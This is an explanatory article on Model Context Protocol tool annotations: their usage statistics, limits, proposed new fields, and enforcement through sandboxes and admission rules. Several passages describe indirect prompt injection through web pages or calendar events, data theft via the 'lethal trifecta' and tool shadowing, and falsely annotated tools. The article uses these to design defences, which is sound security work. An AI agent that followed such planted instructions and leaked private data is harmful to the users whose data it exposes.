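The most common combination was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. About 80% of the largest publisher's tools have it, as calculated from the published percentages. The combination could be correct for a large collection of lookup tools, or it could come from a template that nobody checked against each tool. Trofimov and Novikov draw no conclusions about what suppliers intended.

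Other suppliers seem to have made some distinctions between their tools. Among servers with several tools and at least one annotation, 76.7% used more than one combination of annotations. But on a typical annotated server, a single combination covered about 79% of the tools.

The census doesn't show how many annotations are true, because the researchers never called the tools. It also leaves out servers that run only on the user's machine, where annotations may be rarer. Shi, Fu and colleagues found annotations on only 325 of the 1,856 tools (17.5%) in 100 GitHub projects. But they collected that sample months before the census and chose projects by popularity, so the lower rate may have little to do with where the servers run.

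Tools declared destructive make up 3.1% of the total, but the share that can destroy something is probably much higher. Yao and colleagues estimate that most destructive tools are not marked as such.

### When every tool gets the same warning

A host that follows the defaults treats a tool without annotations as one that can modify or delete data and contact external systems. This is a sensible starting point for a program that has to make a decision, but it makes for poor warnings.

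Of the 54,064 tools outside the largest publisher's collection, about 25,500 have no annotations, and suppliers declared about 1,700 destructive. A host that followed the defaults would show a warning for both groups. At most about one in 16 of the tools with warnings would have one because a supplier had declared something, and the rest would have one only because a field was left empty.

A calculator without annotations and a tool that empties a mailbox would both produce the same dialog, such as "This tool may make destructive changes." After approving the calculator a few times, the user learns that the dialog usually means nothing. Yao and colleagues estimate that a host following the defaults would show it before nearly all destructive calls, but also before calls to most of the harmless tools they examined.

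The defaults give suppliers a reason to fill in the fields, since an annotated tool causes fewer interruptions. But the quickest way to get rid of the dialog is to set `readOnlyHint` to true, whatever the tool does.

A host can make the warnings more useful by separating a declared danger from a missing answer. The C# kit stores each hint as true, false or unspecified, so a program can tell the two apart. The host could then use different messages:

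- **Declared:** "The supplier states that this tool can delete or overwrite data."
- **Missing:** "The supplier has not stated whether this tool deletes data."

The second message would help an administrator more than a user. A user who gets it in the middle of a task can do little except guess, but an administrator who gets it once, before approval, can ask the supplier or read the code.

As of March 2026, no client displayed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them, according to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol. They considered GitHub's read-only mode the closest equivalent in production. About 17% of its users had turned it on.

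### Annotating `sync_notes`

A careful supplier might annotate the tool like this:

```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": false,
  "openWorldHint": true
}
```

These are the default values, so a host that fills in missing fields with the defaults would treat this supplier the same as one who provided no annotations.

Two of the values are also debatable. A second call with the same folder usually has no further effect on the notes, so a supplier might set `idempotentHint` to true. But the second call sends another usage count, and if somebody has deleted a note from the cloud since the first, it deletes that note from the computer too.

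`openWorldHint` is harder to interpret. The C# reference defines an open world as an unpredictable or changing set of entities, as in web search, and a closed world as a well-defined set. `sync_notes` always contacts the same two services, the supplier's cloud and an analytics company, so the supplier could honestly set the field to false even though the tool uploads every note. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge that "external" may mean outside the company network in one setting and outside the computer in another.

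Whichever values the supplier picks, the annotations leave out most of what the administrator needed to know:

- **Recipient.** No field names the supplier's cloud or the analytics service, or distinguishes the full text of a note from a usage count.
- **Extent of the deletion.** `destructiveHint` has the same value for a tool that removes one note and a tool that erases a disk.
- **Undo.** Nothing indicates whether the user can restore a deleted note.
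- **Cost.** A call that charges a credit card has no field of its own.

A supplier can disclose such facts elsewhere in the definition. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes `execute_sql`, a tool for the BigQuery database service. One parameter specifies the project billed for the query, and another, `dryRun`, returns statistics about the job without running it. An agent can use this preview to avoid an expensive mistake, but a host has no general way to tell that this tool has a preview or what the parameter is called.

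Splitting the tool would make the annotations more useful. A separate upload tool could have `destructiveHint` set to false, provided that uploading doesn't overwrite an older copy in the cloud, and only the tool that applies deletions would need the warning. The host could then allow uploads and ask the user about deletions, though the annotations still wouldn't identify the recipient.

### Proposals for more fields

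Anyone can propose a change to the protocol through a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). These are the SEPs on tool annotations and closely related features that the maintainers listed in March 2026 or that were on an April discussion agenda.

| Proposal | Subject | Status in March | Status in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1487 | `trustedHint` | Proposal | – |
| SEP-1560 | `secretHint` | Proposal | – |
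| SEP-1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal | – |
| SEP-1862 | Checks before a call ("tool resolution") | – | Draft |
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity | Draft | Draft |
| SEP-1984 | Comprehensive annotations for governance and user interfaces | Draft | Draft |
| SEP-2417 | Model preferences for tools | – | Draft |

Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* creates a group to consider these proposals together and sets its agenda. People from GitHub and OpenAI lead the group, which also has members from Microsoft, Cloudflare and Nordstrom. It can recommend changes but can't adopt them.

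As of November 28, the official index of the Model Context Protocol listed none of the seven proposals as accepted or final. The next version of the specification is due on March 30, 2027, and a proposal must be final about two and a half months earlier to be included. The protocol's November 16 roadmap doesn't include tool annotations among its planned deliverables, and proposals outside its priority areas wait longer and must meet a higher standard. Anyone writing a tool declaration today will therefore probably have to work with the four existing fields for a good while.

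#### Looking at tools in combination

GitHub and OpenAI wrote the proposal on trust and sensitivity after running into gaps while using the protocol in their own products. One reason for such fields is that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. Data theft becomes possible when an agent has all three parts of what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from outsiders, and a way to send data out. Indirect prompt injection through a web page or calendar event can then make the agent read private data and send it out.

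Several of the proposals would let a host detect when a session combines outside content, private data and a tool that can send data. Suppose an agent reads a web page and then tries to search the user's email. With suitable fields, the host could mark the session as exposed to outside content when the page arrives, and from then on require approval for any tool that can send data. The existing `openWorldHint` supports only a rough version of this rule.

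Even a field for "can send private data out" would be too coarse for `sync_notes`, because it omits the recipient. A planted instruction could get the agent to sync a folder of passwords, but the passwords would go to Note Sync, not to the attacker. The notes' owner might object to that too, but the risk is different from that of a tool that can send email to anyone, and the host needs the recipient to tell the two apart.

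#### Would a recipient field pass the maintainers' questions?

The maintainers suggest five questions for judging a new annotation. Readers can try them on a hypothetical field, `sendsTo`, that lists where a tool sends data.

1. *Which host behavior would change?* One of the maintainers, Jonathan Hefner, raised this about an early draft of SEP-1984. For `sendsTo` the answer is clear, because a host could block recipients that a company hasn't approved.
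2. *Is the field useful without trust?* Partly. A listed recipient gives the administrator something to check, while an empty list proves nothing.
3. *Could the existing `_meta` field handle it?* A supplier can already put extra information there under a name of its own. But a host that has never heard of that name will ignore it.
4. *Does it help with combinations?* Yes, for the reason in the previous example.
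5. *Is it a hint or a contract?* If its value depends on being true, the maintainers want something else to enforce it, such as the permission system or the environment the tool runs in.

The last question is the hardest to answer for `sendsTo`, and for almost any field about side effects. A company that relies on the list to protect client records needs it to be accurate.

The third question suggests a way to start without waiting for a new standard. The supplier of `sync_notes` could publish this, under an invented name:

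```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example/effects": {
    "deletes": "notes in folder that are gone from the cloud",
    "sendsTo": [
      {"host": "cloud.notesync.example", "data": "full note text"},
      {"host": "stats.example", "data": "usage count"}
    ],
    "undo": "none",
    "cost": "none"
  }
}
```

A company that runs both its hosts and its servers could act on such a field immediately. If the field proved useful, the maintainers would have evidence from practice, which they say they prefer to a design document alone.

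Developers may not use a field even after it is standardized. The protocol has separate annotations for content, which mark who a piece of text is for and how important it is. According to the November roadmap, most developers haven't adopted these annotations, and they may be deprecated.

### Approaches outside the annotation fields

#### Warnings written for the model

Shi, Fu and colleagues propose putting security guidance in a tool's description. They studied 53 reported vulnerabilities in tool servers and found that 81.13% involved outside input reaching a sensitive operation without proper checks. For example, a tool in the Markdownify server was described as "Convert a webpage to markdown" and accepted almost any address, so an attacker could use it to fetch pages meant only for the server's own network. A developer added a filter, but a user later pointed out it was easy to bypass.

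The program SpellSmith works out which risky operations a tool can perform and adds guidance about misuse to the tool's description. It then has the model review its intended call before making it. In a test with 792 malicious prompts, 0.13% of attacks succeeded, equivalent to one.

That result depends on the extra review as well as the description. The researchers also assume an honest supplier, so the method protects an honest supplier's tool from misuse but doesn't help against a supplier who hides an upload. The flaw in the code still affects any program that calls the tool without a model reading the warning. A supplier might reasonably add such a warning on the day a flaw is discovered, and then fix the code.

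#### Contracts about repeating, previewing and undoing

Trofimov and Novikov study what happens when several tool calls belong together. In their example, an agent has 1,500 euros for a trip and books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both tools work correctly, but the two bookings together exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a flight that can't be refunded.

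They catalogue eight failures of this kind. In one of the simplest, an agent tries to pay an invoice, but the connection drops before it gets a reply. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it assumes success, the invoice may remain unpaid. A refund isn't safe either, because the first payment may never have happened.

To deal with such cases, a host needs to know what the tool offers:

- a way to repeat a request safely, such as an identifier that lets the supplier recognize the second attempt as the same payment
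- a way to check whether the first attempt worked
- a preview, or a temporary hold that expires
- a way to undo the action, and the conditions under which it works

The four annotations cover almost none of this. `idempotentHint` can indicate that repeating a call is safe, but it doesn't provide the identifier. No field covers checking, holding or undoing. Long-running tasks, which the July 2026 revision moved from the core protocol into an extension, give the host a handle for checking on a job, but the handle can be lost in transit. BigQuery's `dryRun` shows that a supplier can build a preview into one tool. Trofimov and Novikov want a standard form, so that hosts don't need separate handling for each tool.

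A standard preview would help users of `sync_notes` more than another warning would, because any host could request the list of notes due for deletion without code written for this one tool. SEP-1862, which proposes checks before a call, may take a similar approach.

Even with a standard contract, an undo can't reverse what people have already done in response to an email. Trofimov and Novikov's model also doesn't cover false declarations, such as a tool declared reversible that isn't. A host can sometimes test whether a tool is reversible. An administrator can delete a test note, call the undo and check whether the note is back, but no call can confirm that a supplier doesn't keep copies.

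#### Signatures, admission rules and registry labels

A signed definition can still be false. If the supplier of `sync_notes` signed "sends data only to Note Sync's cloud", the signature would be valid even with the analytics call in the code. But the signature would make the supplier easier to hold responsible, since they couldn't claim that someone else wrote the sentence.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) moves the decision to whoever runs the host. Metere, whose company makes an agent called Enclawed, wanted it to use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers safely. The protocol has no rules for which servers a host may use, how sensitive a task each server may be used for, or which of a server's tools are allowed. The proposed extension adds these checks before the host admits a server. An administrator could allow a tool that reads the calendar and refuse the one that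 deletes events, regardless of how the supplier had annotated them.

A registry could also check annotations before publishing a server. It might run a program like DCIChecker on the code and withhold a "read-only" label from any tool that deletes files. The label would have to apply to one exact version of the code. For a remote server, the registry couldn't confirm which code the supplier was running.

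| Approach | What it discloses | Who vouches for it | What a host can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four annotations | Broad types of effect | The supplier | Its own prompts and rules |
| Trust and sensitivity fields | Involvement of private or outside data | The supplier | Limits on combining tools |
| Security-aware description | How someone could misuse the tool | Whoever writes the text | Nothing, since the model may ignore it |
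| Transactional contract | Whether a call can be repeated, previewed or undone | The supplier | A preview before each risky call |
| Signed definition | The publisher, and any alteration | The holder of the signing key | Rejection of altered text |
| Admission rules | Which servers and tools are allowed, and for what data | Whoever runs the host | Refusal of everything else |
| Registry label | The result of the registry's check | The registry | Use of labeled versions only |

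### Is a declaration worth anything if the supplier may lie?

People have disagreed about how much clients should rely on annotations since they were first proposed. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered what a client could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers decided to call every field a hint and let each host choose how much weight to give it.

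The defaults strengthen the skeptics' case. A host that ignores an untrusted server's annotations, as the schema reference recommends, assumes by default that each tool is destructive. It would assume this whether the supplier had declared the tool destructive or read-only, so the existing annotations have no effect on a host that follows the recommendation. They can do harm, however, if a careless host skips its confirmation for a tool that the supplier has falsely marked read-only.

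The skeptics would rather put the effort into limiting which files a tool can open, which addresses it can reach, and what its passwords and access tokens permit. These limits work against both careless and dishonest suppliers. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents tend to prefer this approach because they see confirmations as friction.

Many companies want more fields. Most of their tools come from their own staff or contracted suppliers, who are far more likely to forget a side effect than to hide one. If the field for deletions is required, a program can easily detect when someone has left it empty. The company can also apply one rule to many tools, such as always requiring approval for destructive ones.

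Without a declaration, an administrator who wants to restrict `sync_notes` to the right addresses must either read the code to find them or allow so much that the restriction hardly matters. Limits also can't show whether an allowed action is what the user wanted. The tool needs permission to delete files in the notes folder, and file permissions can't distinguish removing a note that somebody deleted on a phone from removing one by mistake.

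Some products already combine hints about a tool's effects with enforced limits. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses the hints to decide which calls need approval. Under its more permissive settings, a call to a tool marked read-only may go through without a prompt. The protection comes from the operating system's sandbox and a separate set of rules, so a falsely marked tool may run without the user being asked, but those limits still apply.

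### "No network access", declared and enforced

Take `copy_notes`, the invented tool that saves a dated copy of the notes and deletes nothing. It runs on the user's computer, and its supplier declares that it needs no network access. A host could enforce that as follows:

1. Read the declaration before starting the server.
2. Start the server in a sandbox with the network turned off.
3. Record any attempt to connect, and report it to the administrator.
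4. Show the user "This tool cannot connect to the internet", which is now a statement about the host's own settings.

If the supplier lied, the upload fails. The user no longer depends on the supplier's honesty for this effect, which answers the skeptics' main objection.

The host should also turn off a tool's network access when the supplier declares nothing. `sync_notes` would then fail the first time anybody tried it, so its supplier would have to declare the addresses it needs to make it work. This is a much better default than a warning, because a missing declaration causes an error during testing instead of another dialog for the user to dismiss.

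The same method works for some of the other effects in the invented declaration, though something gets through nearly every time.

| Declared for `sync_notes` | How the host could limit it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes notes in `folder` | Give access to that folder only | The tool deletes the wrong notes in it |
| Sends notes to the supplier's cloud | Allow that address | The supplier misuses the notes |
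| Sends a usage count to `stats.example` | Block the address, if the tool works without it | If allowed, the tool sends note text there too |
| No undo | Copy the folder before each call | Little, as long as the tool can't reach the copy |
| No cost | Give the tool no payment details | The supplier bills the user's account |

The fourth row is the most useful for this tool. By making a copy first, the host provides the undo that the supplier didn't.

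#### Where it stops working

A tool can send data it shouldn't over a connection it is permitted to make. `postmark-mcp` had to connect to Postmark's email service to work, and it sent the blind copies through that same service. Even if the supplier had truthfully declared "connects only to Postmark" and the host had fully enforced it, the copies would still have gone out.

Data can also leave through other tools, as in shadowing. Turning off the network for `copy_notes` doesn't stop the agent from sending the notes with a trusted email tool. The host therefore also needs rules for the whole session, such as requiring approval for every outgoing message once the agent has read private notes. `copy_notes` could also write the notes to a folder that another program uploads automatically, which the host can prevent by limiting where the tool may write.

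The biggest gap is remote servers, because the host can't turn off the network on a supplier's machine, and whatever it sends in a call has already left the user's computer. Nearly half the servers in Trofimov and Novikov's snapshot (9,234 of 18,688) had a remote address.

The host can still limit what it gives a remote server. If a server from another company works on the user's email, the user can give it a read-only access token, and the email provider will then refuse any deletion the server attempts. The specification also lets a server offer different tools depending on the permissions in a request, so an honest server can leave out the ones that wouldn't work.

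A draft extension for files would give the host control over uploads as well. According to a November 10 post on the Model Context Protocol's blog, a supplier would mark a parameter as a file and state which types and sizes the tool accepts. The host, not the model, would fill in that parameter after the user approves. If no user is present, the company's policy would decide. The maintainers hope to finish the extension before the end of 2026, but there was no working implementation when they published the post.

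If `sync_notes` used this design, the user could see which notes it was about to send and withhold any of them. A local version would also have to run without direct access to the folder, or it could read the notes without going through the host. The user and the supplier would still have to settle what happens to the notes after they are sent, because the host can't enforce a declaration such as "deleted after 30 days". A company that depends on such a declaration should get it in writing, with a right to audit.
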